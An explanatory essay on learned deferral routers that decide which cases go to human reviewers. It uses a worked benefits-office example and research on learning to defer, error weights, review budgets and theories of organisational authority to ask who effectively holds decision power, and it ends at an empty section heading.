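# Who holds decision authority when a learned rule picks the cases humans review

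## What is a deferral router, and what choices does it contain?

A deferral router is a rule, usually learned from data, that determines whether a machine or a human decides each case. Organisations use these rules when they receive more cases than their staff can read. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

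Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough caseworkers for 1,000. Its software estimates each claimant's chance of qualifying, grants or refuses 9,000 claims without human review, and sends the other 1,000 to caseworkers. Large-scale automation of benefit claims is not new. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of Employment Insurance (EI) Automation and Modernization* found that nearly 66% of initial and renewal claims were fully or partially automated in 2012–13. That figure includes both claims that no official handled and claims that software only helped process.

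The office's system consists of a machine predictor, a router and a reviewer. The machine predictor is the software that estimates and rules on claims. The router determines which claims to defer, meaning pass on to the reviewer, a caseworker who then decides them. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) represents the whole system as a triplet (f, g, h). For a case x, the router g(x) outputs 0 or 1. The system returns the machine's answer f(x) when g(x) = 0 and the human's answer h(x) when g(x) = 1.

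Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides without a human, here 90%. The review budget, b, is the largest share that the organisation can ask humans to decide, here 10%, so coverage cannot fall below 1 − b. The router computes a routing score for each case, ideally the machine's expected loss minus the human's, where loss is a number for how bad an error is. Cases that score above the threshold, t, go to a human.

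The budget and the threshold t depend on each other. Palomba and colleagues describe a common procedure: score a sample of held-back cases and set t at the percentile that leaves the desired share below it. With a 10% budget, t is the 90th percentile. An office can set t this way without anyone asking what a score of that size means for a claimant.

### Three designs and their history

The oldest design is a confidence cut-off, the "reject option" that Chow studied in papers of 1957 and 1970. A classifier may decline to answer, but each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, so the classifier does best to answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. With c = 0.2, the office's software would rule on the claims where it is at least 80% sure and pass the rest to a human reviewer.

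A cut-off of this kind ignores who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) made that objection when it proposed "learning to defer", which means training a router so that machine and human together make fewer or less serious errors. Its example is a program for detecting melanoma that does badly on unpigmented tumours. A cut-off would send those cases to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them and patients would do better with the program's uncertain answer. The paper also proves that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every example, a condition few workplaces meet.

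The second design compares the two error rates. Developers train the predictor as usual, train another model to estimate how often the reviewer gets such cases right, and send each case to whichever is likelier to be correct. Suppose claim A comes from a self-employed applicant with complicated income records. The software is 60% confident, and caseworkers get such claims wrong 45% of the time. On claim B, the software is 90% confident, and caseworkers get such claims wrong 2% of the time. An 80% confidence cut-off sends A to staff and leaves B with the software. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the routing scores are 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 for A and 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 for B, so a comparison with the threshold at zero leaves A with the software and sends B to staff.

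In the third design, developers train router and predictor together. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri pioneered joint training in 2016. Mozannar and Sontag worked out how to do it with a human expert whose errors vary from case to case. Both parts minimise a single loss for the whole system,

L(f, g) = E[(1 − g(x)) · loss(f(x), y) + g(x) · loss(h(x), y)],

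where y is the right answer and E is the average over cases. Minimising this directly is computationally hard. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train on a smoother substitute, which always rewards the correct answer and rewards "defer" only on examples that the human got right. They proved the substitute consistent: its ideal minimiser is also the best possible predictor and router for the original loss.

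Joint training matters because a predictor has limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple predictor trained alone on both groups fails to separate the classes in either. Trained jointly, it can fit only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. So if the office later cuts its review budget, some claims that used to go to caseworkers will go to a predictor that never had to learn how to classify them.

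Retraining a large model is expensive, however, so much recent work keeps the predictor fixed and learns only the router. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) consider it desirable to be able to change such a router's deferral rate without full retraining. This is convenient, but it also means that changing one number can shift thousands of claims from people to software with nothing else altered.

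Research since 2020 has mostly focused on relaxing assumptions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lists work on poorly calibrated estimates, scarce data and deferral to several experts, and drops the assumption that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's router tracks the reviewer's recent record and defers less when that record worsens. The experiments use simulated reviewers, as is common in this field, which has developed the mathematics of routing much further than it has tested routers in working offices.

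### The choices inside the router

*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) warns that a poorly fitted router can jeopardise the entire workflow. Even when a router is fitted well, people have to choose what it is fitted to. Technical papers mostly take these choices as given, so the account below of who makes each one is based on how organisations that use routers typically run, not on a survey.

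| Choice | In the benefits office | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each kind of error | How much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment | Policy staff if someone asks them, otherwise developers |
| Review budget | The share of claims caseworkers can take | Senior management, through staffing |
| Threshold | The score above which a claim goes to a caseworker | Developers or operations staff, to fit the budget |
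| Input features | What the router can read about a claim | Developers, within the limits of the form and the law |
| Data on past human decisions | Whose rulings, from which years | Developers, from whatever records exist |
| Default when the queue is full | Whether the claim waits or the machine's answer stands | Operations managers or the supplier |
| Right to change any of these | Who can alter a setting, and with whose approval | The body in charge of the programme, or its delegate |

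The loss is probably the most political choice, though it looks like the most technical. Many papers count every error as 1, which treats a family wrongly refused and a payment wrongly made as equally bad. Suppose the software estimates that a claimant has a 20% chance of qualifying. With equal losses, refusing has an expected loss of 0.2 and granting one of 0.8, so the software refuses. If a wrongful refusal counts as 5, the expected loss from refusing rises to 1.0 while granting stays at 0.8, so the software grants the claim on the same estimate. The loss can also change which cases go to human review. If a caseworker errs one time in ten in either direction, the routing score (the software's expected loss minus the caseworker's) is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 under equal losses and 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62 under the unequal ones, enough to move the claim a long way up the review list. *Cost-Sensitive Learning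 to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) treats both error losses and staff capacity as explicit inputs, but somebody still has to supply the figures.

The budget for human review can override the comparison between machine and human. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give the example of a company or hospital with a policy of assigning 90% of tasks to a model and 10% to a human expert. The best rule under this quota gives the human the 10% of cases where the human's advantage is largest. Even if the human were better on every case, the model would still decide 90% of them. An organisation can instead set a penalty for each deferral, as Soen and colleagues do, so that the threshold stays fixed and the number of reviews varies. Most public offices have a fixed payroll, which pushes them towards the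 quota.

A router's input features limit what it can learn about when to defer. Madras and colleagues assume that the human has information the model lacks, which is often the reason for having a human at all. For example, a claimant's letter explaining why she filed late may be what lets a caseworker get the claim right. A router that uses only the form's numerical fields can learn that caseworkers do well on late claims in general, but it can't identify which late claims come with a good letter.

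Estimating the human's error requires records of human decisions, ideally alongside the correct answers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) say it is often unfeasible to obtain human predictions for every case, or correct labels that do not come from those same humans. The labels are a particular problem for a benefits office, because its record of whether a claimant qualified is often just an earlier caseworker's ruling. When it is, the router learns how well reviewers agree with past rulings, and repeating an old bias in those rulings counts as accuracy.

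Once the system is running, the router also affects the data it later receives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which only deferred cases show whether the machine was right. Early overconfidence about one type of case can then persist, because the system stops deferring the cases that would expose it.

Saketos and colleagues also limit how many waiting cases their experts can hold. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer a case, so the machine's answer stands. Before the queue fills, the threshold for deferral changes with the backlog, because each extra deferral delays the cases behind it. The same claim might therefore reach a caseworker in a quiet week but not in a busy one. An office could instead let claims wait, which protects human review but delays decisions for people who need the money now.

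The last item, the router owner, governs the others. The owner is the person or body with the power to set or change the router, whether or not they built it, and can be hard to identify. The Canada Employment Insurance Commission's *Program administration and delivery* describes a four-member commission, representing government, workers and employers, that reviews and approves employment insurance policies and has delegated day-to-day operations to a department and its service arm. A routing threshold could plausibly be treated as policy, which would go before the commission, or as an operational setting, which might never reach it.

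### Deferral is not advice

In deferral, the human decides a deferred case alone, whereas in advice the human decides every case and can see the machine's answer. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) says that deferral allocates authority over the final decision, while the paper's own system allocates only information, by selecting the cases in which a human sees extra information.

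Britain's Department for Work and Pensions describes an advice system. A spokesperson told The Independent that a caseworker always makes the decision on a benefit award, and the department says in its risk assessment that it has trained staff to check the tool's result and not simply accept it. The need for such training suggests a risk with advice systems, which is that a person may hold the authority but exercise very little of it. Deferral carries the opposite risk, since most claimants never reach a person. Some systems combine advice and deferral. *DeCoDe* (2025) describes one that chooses for each case between the machine alone, the human alone and both together, so the router also determines what kind of human involvement a case gets.

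### Control over rules and control over cases

Someone with rule-level control decides in advance how an organisation will handle a whole class of cases. A manager who lowers t so that more claims reach caseworkers is using this control.

A person has case-level control if they consider the particular case before it is decided. The caseworkers have this control over the 1,000 claims they review each month, but nobody has it over the other 9,000.

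Meaningful human control, a requirement that first arose in debates about weapons, means that humans control a system's decisions in a way that leaves them responsible for those decisions. Philosophers disagree about what this control requires, and having a person press a button at the end may not be enough.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists, among the risks of deferral, unclear accountability when a model and a human share a decision. In the benefits office, the software and the caseworkers share a caseload, but each claim has only one decider. The software decides nine claims in ten, and the human choices behind those outcomes are the ones that went into the predictor and the router. Is setting the router the consequential decision, so that whoever sets it holds the real authority over the claims? If so, do they have meaningful human control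 over individual cases that they will never see?

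## How does moving the threshold change what happens to individuals?

A threshold determines whether software or a caseworker rules on a claim, which changes the result only if the two would have ruled differently. Theorem 3 of *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) gives the best possible rule for choosing which cases to defer to humans when the predictor is fixed and human time is limited.

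### The optimal rule, step by step

For a case x, write M(x) for the machine's expected loss and H(x) for the human's, averaged over the caseworkers who might receive it. The routing score is the difference, s(x) = M(x) − H(x), and the loss for the whole system given earlier rearranges to

L = E[M(x)] − E[g(x) · s(x)],

where g(x) is 1 if the router defers the case and 0 if it does not.

The first term is the loss if the machine decided every case, and the router doesn't affect it. The second term is how much deferral reduces that loss. With no limit on reviews, each case can be routed independently of the others, and the best threshold is zero.

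A budget ties the cases together, because the share of deferred cases, E[g(x)], may no longer exceed b. The usual way to handle such a limit is to put a price τ on every review (mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier). The router then maximises E[g(x) · (s(x) − τ)], so it defers a case only if s(x) is greater than τ. What remains is to find the price at which the demand for reviews fits the supply. Okati and colleagues show that it is the value of τ, zero or higher, that minimises

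τ · b + E[max(s(x) − τ, 0)].

When τ rises a little, the first term grows at the rate b, and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of cases that score above τ. These rates are equal when a share b of cases scores above τ, and that value of τ is the threshold t. If less than a share b of cases has a positive score, t is zero and some reviews go unused, because deferring more cases would only add errors.

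Nobody can compute s(x) exactly for a new claim, because that requires knowing the right answer and the caseworker's likely ruling. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second model on past cases to imitate the theorem's optimal rule. A working router applies an estimate of that rule, and how much we can conclude from the estimate about one claimant is a separate problem.

### Ten thousand claims

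Suppose the office's 10,000 monthly claims fall into four groups. The router can distinguish between the groups but not between claims within a group, and every error counts as 1.

| Group | Claims | Machine error rate | Human error rate | Routing score | Errors if machine decides | Errors if humans decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1% | 4% | −0.03 | 60 | 240 |
| B | 2,000 | 6% | 5% | 0.01 | 120 | 100 |
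| C | 1,200 | 15% | 8% | 0.07 | 180 | 96 |
| D | 800 | 30% | 12% | 0.18 | 240 | 96 |

The optimal rule fills the available reviews from the highest score downwards.

| Claims humans decide | Reviews | Threshold | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.18 or higher | 600 |
| D | 800 | From 0.07 to just under 0.18 | 456 |
| C and D | 2,000 | From 0.01 to just under 0.07 | 372 |
| B, C and D | 4,000 | From 0 to just under 0.01 | 352 |
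| All | 10,000 | Below −0.03 | 532 |

The first 800 reviews prevent 144 errors, the next 1,200 prevent 84, and the 2,000 after that prevent only 20. Reviewing group A as well would add 180 errors, because caseworkers do worse than the software on its simple claims. Following the theorem never leads to reviewing group A, because the threshold cannot fall below zero.

Okati and colleagues saw a similar pattern on two public datasets. Their system made the fewest errors when it could defer to humans on up to 80% of tweets labelled for hate speech and up to 60% of galaxy images. In both datasets, the "true" answer was the one most annotators had chosen, which probably favours the humans.

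The threshold also determines how many errors one more review would prevent. With 800 reviews, the next one would go to group C and prevent 0.07 errors on average, so about 14 extra reviews would prevent one wrong decision. With 2,000 reviews, the next would go to group B, where it takes 100 to prevent one. Senior managers who set the staffing level are choosing between these outcomes, whether or not they have seen the figures. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a programme can screen only some of the people who may need help. It finds that expanding capacity is very effective when capacity is small, while better predictions matter more when the existing ones are poor. An office with very few caseworkers might therefore help claimants more by hiring than by improving its router.

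### Why one claim depends on the others

Okati and colleagues write the threshold with three subscripts, for the population of cases P, the budget b and the model. A change in any of them can move a person's case from a caseworker to the software.

A change in the population can move the threshold. The office has 800 reviews a month, and all of them go to group D. Then 800 more claims arrive from people affected by a new regulation, on which the software errs 40% of the time and caseworkers 12%. These claims score 0.28, above group D's 0.18, so they get all 800 reviews. The threshold rises to at least 0.18, and the software decides every D claim. A D claimant's chance of a wrong decision rises from 12% to 30%, and the expected number of errors in the group from 96 to 240, though nothing about these people or their claims has changed. If the office sets its threshold by percentile, this happens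 without anyone making a decision about them. The new allocation is still optimal in the theorem's sense, because any other use of the 800 reviews would produce more errors in total.

A budget cut works the same way. If the office's budget falls from 2,000 reviews to 800, the software decides group C's cases again and total errors rise from 372 to 456.

A new model can also move people out of human review and leave them worse off, even if it is more accurate than the old one. Suppose an update cuts the software's error rate on group D from 30% to 18%, with 800 reviews available. D's score drops to 0.06, just below C's 0.07, so the reviews go to C instead. The error rate for D claimants rises from 12% with caseworkers to 18% with the software. Total errors fall from 456 to 448, and D claimants are the only people left worse off.

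These figures assume that the software's error rate on a group stays the same when the router changes. That is optimistic if developers trained the two together, because the software may never have learned to handle the cases that the router sent to people. Okati and colleagues showed this in a simulation on 72 artificial data points. A model trained on all cases, paired with its own best router, had an average loss of 0.0020, while a model trained alongside a router had a loss of 0.0009. With the first model's router, the second model's loss rose to 0.0031, because it now received some of the cases that its training had left to people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* argues against joint training in real workplaces for this reason, since staff have days off and work different schedules.

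Sometimes two people with identical files get different treatment. Say the office has 1,000 reviews, enough for all of group D and 200 of the 1,200 claims in group C. Every C claim has the same score, so a strict threshold either leaves 200 reviews unused or exceeds the budget by 1,000. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows that the exact optimum in such cases requires a random draw, which here would give each C claim a one in six chance of reaching a caseworker. Without a draw, the router would have to fit whole groups into the budget. The paper proves that finding the best fit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Ties are rare when scores are finely graded but common when the scores come from a short form with a few tick-boxes.

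A monthly budget also leaves out timing. Saketos and colleagues study a queue in which the experts are always right. The best rule there sends a case to an expert when the machine's accuracy on cases of that type is below 1 − q/c, where c is the cost of a wrong machine answer and q is the full cost of one more review, including the delay it causes to later cases. Suppose c is 1, and q is 0.1 when the queue is empty and 0.25 when it is long. The cut-off then falls from 90% to 75% as the queue grows, so if the software is 80% accurate on a type of claim, a caseworker reviews such a claim when the queue is empty but not when it is long. The cut-off also depends on how much of the planning period remains.

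Social media platforms have this problem on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They report that platforms typically use two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. Software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Because the thresholds are fixed, a surge of borderline posts creates a backlog, while in quiet periods reviewers have time for posts they are never sent. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to human review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the expected loss from the delay. They estimate the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post is less likely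 to get human review when more of them are ahead of it.

Soen and colleagues use a fixed penalty per deferral instead of a quota, which avoids most of this dependence. With a penalty of 0.1, caseworkers still review group D's claims when the 800 new claims arrive, but the office has to do 1,600 reviews that month. A change of model can still move a claim across the threshold by changing its score.

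### Only disagreements change outcomes

Suppose the office finds the staff for 2,000 reviews and lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05, which moves all 1,200 people in group C from the software to caseworkers. Most of those people will get the same answer as before.

Each claim has two possible outcomes, grant or refuse, so the software and the caseworker reach different results only when exactly one of them is wrong. The software would be wrong on 180 of the 1,200 claims and caseworkers on 96. If k is the number that both would get wrong, the number of people whose outcome changes is

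(180 − k) + (96 − k) = 276 − 2k.

The overlap k, the number of claims that both the software and a caseworker would get wrong, can be anything from 0 to 96. Errors fall by 84 whatever the overlap, but the number of people who get a different outcome ranges from 84 to 276. If k is 96, 84 people get a right decision in place of a wrong one and nobody loses. If k is 0, 180 people gain, but 96 whom the software would have treated correctly get a wrong decision from a caseworker. If the two sets of errors were independent within the group, k would be about 14 and about 247 outcomes would change. The office can't work out k from the two error rates alone. It would need rulings from both the software and a caseworker on the same claims.

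The same sum for all four groups shows that the outcome of between 428 and 1,132 of the 10,000 claims depends on who decides them. For at least 8,868 claimants, the result is the same at any router setting and depends on the benefit rules, the facts on file and the errors that software and caseworkers share. This counts against calling the router the consequential decision for the whole caseload, although several hundred households a month is still a lot of people. These figures assume that caseworkers stay as accurate when their caseload changes, and they leave out anything a claimant values in human review besides the result.

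*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI model Sonnet with panels of three online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its answer deceptive. The panel was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Whether the answer was correct therefore depended on which of them decided in 28.2% of cases. The model alone was right 65.3% of the time and the panels 62.5%. A router that always picked the right one when only one was right would have scored 78.0%, and a router that always picked the wrong one would have scored 49.8%.

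Real routers fell far short of the upper figure. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human–model pairing, and even with the best routing method for each, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of human and model alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had found less room for improvement with an older model, GPT-5-mini. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, and routing added 0.4 points to the model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so humans and models would probably disagree less often on routine benefit claims. A router's owner can change outcomes only where the human and model disagree, and these results suggest that the share the owner can reliably improve is smaller still.

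### How error weights reorder the queue

So far a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant have each counted as one error. Weighting them unequally moved a single claim up the review list in the earlier example, and it can also change which group gets the caseworkers. Suppose the software's rulings stay the same, errors in groups A and B divide evenly between the two kinds, and errors in groups C and D break down as follows.

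| Group and decider | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, machine | 13% | 2% | 15% |
| C, human | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| D, machine | 3% | 27% | 30% |
| D, human | 2% | 10% | 12% |

If a wrongful refusal counts as w and a wrongful grant as 1, the routing scores are

C: 0.08w − 0.01

D: 0.01w + 0.17.

With w = 1, these values are 0.07 for C and 0.18 for D, so D goes first. With w = 5, they are 0.39 and 0.22, so C goes first. The order reverses at a weight of about 2.6. If the office has 800 reviews, moving them from D to C results in 56 fewer wrongful refusals and 144 more wrongful grants, raising total errors from 456 to 544. Each allocation is optimal under its own weights. More data on claims will not settle which is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to refuse an eligible family than to pay an ineligible one.

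Several papers make this point about classifiers in general. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that popular software packages weight both kinds of error equally by default, and calls the choice of weights a normative decision even when the data scientist keeps the default. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) argues that building a classifier means managing inductive risk, the risk of acting on a conclusion that turns out to be false. On this view, the data do not determine the model, so modellers have to make social value judgements when they set the costs of errors. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions based on this idea. In one, a language model has to decide whether to intervene with a student who may drop out, but the question gives no cost for an unnecessary intervention.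 The correct response is to report a probability and make no decision, since without that cost "no threshold exists".

An organisation that never states a weight may still be using one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes fraud-detection experiments that aimed to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of honest applicants. Alves, Leitão and colleagues calculated that this target implied a cost ratio of 0.057, which makes a missed fraud about 17.5 times as bad as a wrongly rejected customer. Someone could easily agree to the 5% target without accepting that ratio. Similarly, in Charusaie and Samadi's framework, each limit on a type of error enters the optimal rule as a penalty whose size the algorithm calculates. A cap on wrongful refusals would therefore reorder the queue much as a higher w does, even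 though nobody chose the weight.

Some philosophers hold that social values must set the threshold for accepting a scientific claim, because evidence alone cannot set a non-arbitrary one. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, object that thresholds based on social values face the same difficulty. A concern for poor families does not tell an office whether w should be 4 or 5, but the office does not need that much precision, since any weight above 2.6 puts group C first. The office also can't suspend judgement as a scientist can, because the 800 reviews will go to somebody.

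The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food benefits in the United States, shows what official weights can look like. The federal government gives each state a payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together but leaves out benefits that the state wrongly denied altogether, according to the anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026). A separate measure covers wrongful denials, but the think tank CBPP (2025) reports that it carries no comparable penalties. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026), from the 2028 fiscal year a state with an error rate of 10% or more must pay 15% of its benefit costs, while a state below 6% pays none. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department.

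These penalties apply to a state's payments in general and are not specific to routers. But if an agency set its router's losses to match them, w would be zero and Group C's score would be −0.01. No one in Group C would then reach a caseworker, no matter how many the agency hired, even though the software wrongly refuses 156 of its members.

Sources disagree about whether the penalties have changed how states treat applicants. CBPP (2026) says some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible people to get benefits. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) compared states that have stronger and weaker incentives to cut their error rates in the law's early years, and found no association between those incentives and falls in caseload. A response common to all states would not show up in that comparison.

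## In what sense does whoever sets the router hold the authority to decide?

The case for treating the router as the consequential decision runs as follows.

1. Software decides most cases, and no human considers them before the decision takes effect.
2. The router determines which cases humans do consider.
3. In some cases, the outcome depends on whether software or a human decides.
4. Therefore, whoever sets the router settles some outcomes that no reviewer can reach.

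Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, takes a similar view of organisations that use cheap machine evaluation. A confidence threshold can change which cases get human attention, and with it who decides in practice, without changing the organisation chart. The article is a conceptual synthesis and leaves open who sets these thresholds and which cases reviewers no longer see.

Changing the standard for trusting a learned rule can shift many decisions from software to people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies software that learns from past decisions whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the standard order or out of it. The software's learned rules resolved 20,181 cases and deferred 1,393. Under a hypothetical policy that followed an audit of those rules, another 2,710 cases would go to people, raising their share from about 6% to 19%. Both policies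 cover the same kidneys and patients and differ only in the standard for trusting a learned rule.

In the benefits office, between 428 and 1,132 of the 10,000 monthly outcomes depend on who decides, so the premises hold there. But they show only that the owner's choice affects those outcomes. People can affect a decision without having authority over it, as a clerk does by losing a file. Theories of power and organisation help explain what more the owner has.

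### Keeping cases off the agenda

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who studied power by watching who won decisions were missing half of it. People also exercise power by keeping decision-making to safe issues, which Bachrach and Baratz called "nondecision-making". For example, if a town council never votes on a factory's pollution, the factory's owners get what they want without having to win a vote.

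A router can do something similar with cases. Caseworkers may be free to grant any claim they see, but the router owner determines which claims they see. A claimant whose letter would have persuaded a caseworker can lose even though no caseworker rejected it. Unlike an issue that never reaches the council, though, a claim that never reaches a caseworker still gets a decision, because the software makes it.

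Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions required nothing beyond the study of ordinary decisions, and that it failed to separate covert control from a bias nobody had arranged. The first objection is easy to accept for a router, since setting a threshold is an ordinary decision and an office can usually find out who made it. The second still matters because the same refusals may come from a manager who raises the threshold to keep a certain type of claim away from sympathetic caseworkers, which is covert control, or from an office that has no such aim and never changed its supplier's default.

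There is some evidence that controlling an agenda matters more than lobbying over the decisions on it. *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power* (Finger, 2019) examined state-level teachers' unions in the United States and found that policy outcomes were more strongly related to measures of a union's ability to set the agenda than to measures of its engagement with legislators. This correlation from state politics supports the general idea but doesn't show how much power a router owner has.

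### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both look into possible projects. The superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If not, she approves whatever he suggests, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. His suggestion therefore prevails with probability

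(1 − E) · e,

although she has the right to overrule him every time. If e is 0.8 and she is informed nine times in ten, he gets his way 8% of the time. If she is informed only one time in ten, he gets his way 72% of the time. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors lose real authority in this way when they have too many subordinates to supervise or too little time before a decision is due.

Suppose the head of the benefits office is formally responsible for all 10,000 claims. Neither the head nor any caseworker is informed about the 9,000 claims that software decides, so real authority over those claims has passed to the software and the people who configured it. The superior in the model chooses how much effort to spend on becoming informed, but in the office the router allocates that effort, so its owner determines which claims are the ones where formal authority is backed by any knowledge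 of the case.

However, the same theory counts against the owner having real authority over every claim. In the model, real authority comes from knowing about the matter being decided, and a router owner usually knows nothing about a particular claimant. Caseworkers have real authority over the 1,000 claims they read, so it is more accurate to say that the owner distributes real authority than holds all of it.

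*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models how a principal chooses whether to give authority to a human or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the principal may also need a human to put effort into learning about the options. A principal who wants that effort is more likely to give the human the authority, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased. If this is right, a router's owner, by choosing who decides each case, can also affect how hard people work and what kind of AI is worth having.

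The best allocation also depends on how people use the AI's information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), leaving a decision to the AI alone is never best if people combine its information with their own perfectly. If they instead overlook how much its information overlaps with their own, then above some level of AI capability the AI alone does better than a human with or without its help. Two owners with identical software could therefore defend opposite settings because they disagree about how well their staff use the AI's information.

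### Discretion moves to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies automated their decisions. Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected what a computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision and printed it, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected.

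Enforcement of speeding rules changed in a similar way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded violations and computers issued fixed fines. The new law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, so a driver could get a different result than before on the same facts. Here, though, the legislature had changed the rules as well as who made the decisions.

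Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts had become the equivalents of the old caseworkers. They have discretion because they must turn vague legal terms into algorithms. For example, an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the students' travel expense rules that they had written into code. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) apply the same idea to organisations that use data science. The shift also has benefits, since an official's personal biases can no longer affect a student's grant.

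Neither agency used a learned router. People reached a human by objecting, so the thesis's phrase "no reviewer can reach" is true only until someone appeals. Few drivers appealed. Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which a superior lets decisions go ahead and reverses one only when the loss from leaving it exceeds the cost of stepping in. Claimants face a similar calculation, and someone who has lost a small payment may not think an appeal worth the trouble. Appeals therefore probably correct the router's effects on large claims better than on small ones.

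### Does choosing the decider choose the outcome?

A router owner never grants or refuses anything. The role may seem the same as that of an official who assigns cases to judges, and who does not decide the cases by assigning them.

This is a good objection if the owner knows nothing about how the deciders differ. But in the benefits office, the software wrongly refuses group C claims more often than caseworkers do. An owner who moves all 1,200 of these claims from caseworkers to software can expect wrongful refusals to rise from 60 to 156, and wrongful grants to fall from 36 to 24. The owner can predict roughly how many more people will be wrongly refused, but not who they will be. The official who assigns cases would be in a similar position if they knew that one judge refused bail far more often than the others.

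Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that someone who can slightly affect a very large number of people may have very little power over any one of them but significant power over them as a group. In this case, each group C claimant's risk of a wrongful refusal rises by eight percentage points, which is a modest effect on one person but a large one across all 1,200.

The owner may also affect what reviewers do with the cases they get. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians produced more false negatives when an AI withheld some of its predictions and left those cases to them. The objection is right that the owner does not decide individual claims, but the owner still has considerable control over the pattern of results.

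### Do the predictor's designers hold more power?

In many systems, the software's designers can prevent more errors than whoever sets the router. In the benefits office, the software makes 600 errors a month, and the best use of 800 reviews prevents 144 of them. If the designers halved the software's error rate in every group, they would prevent 300 errors without any reviews. The best use of 800 reviews would then prevent only 24 of the remaining 300. As software improves relative to caseworkers, routing cases to them prevents fewer errors.

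The designers also influence the router, since a software update can move claims out of human review, as it did for group D.

The router owner can make the predictor irrelevant to a case. If there are enough caseworkers, the owner can immediately move group D from the software to them without retraining anything, and the designers can't reverse this unless they also control the router. This power matters most when a predictor turns out to be bad at something, since changing the threshold is usually quicker than building a new model. The router owner and the designers can both have authority over the same caseload, so the objection is a problem only for the view that the router owner has all of it.

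### How much choice do budgets and laws leave?

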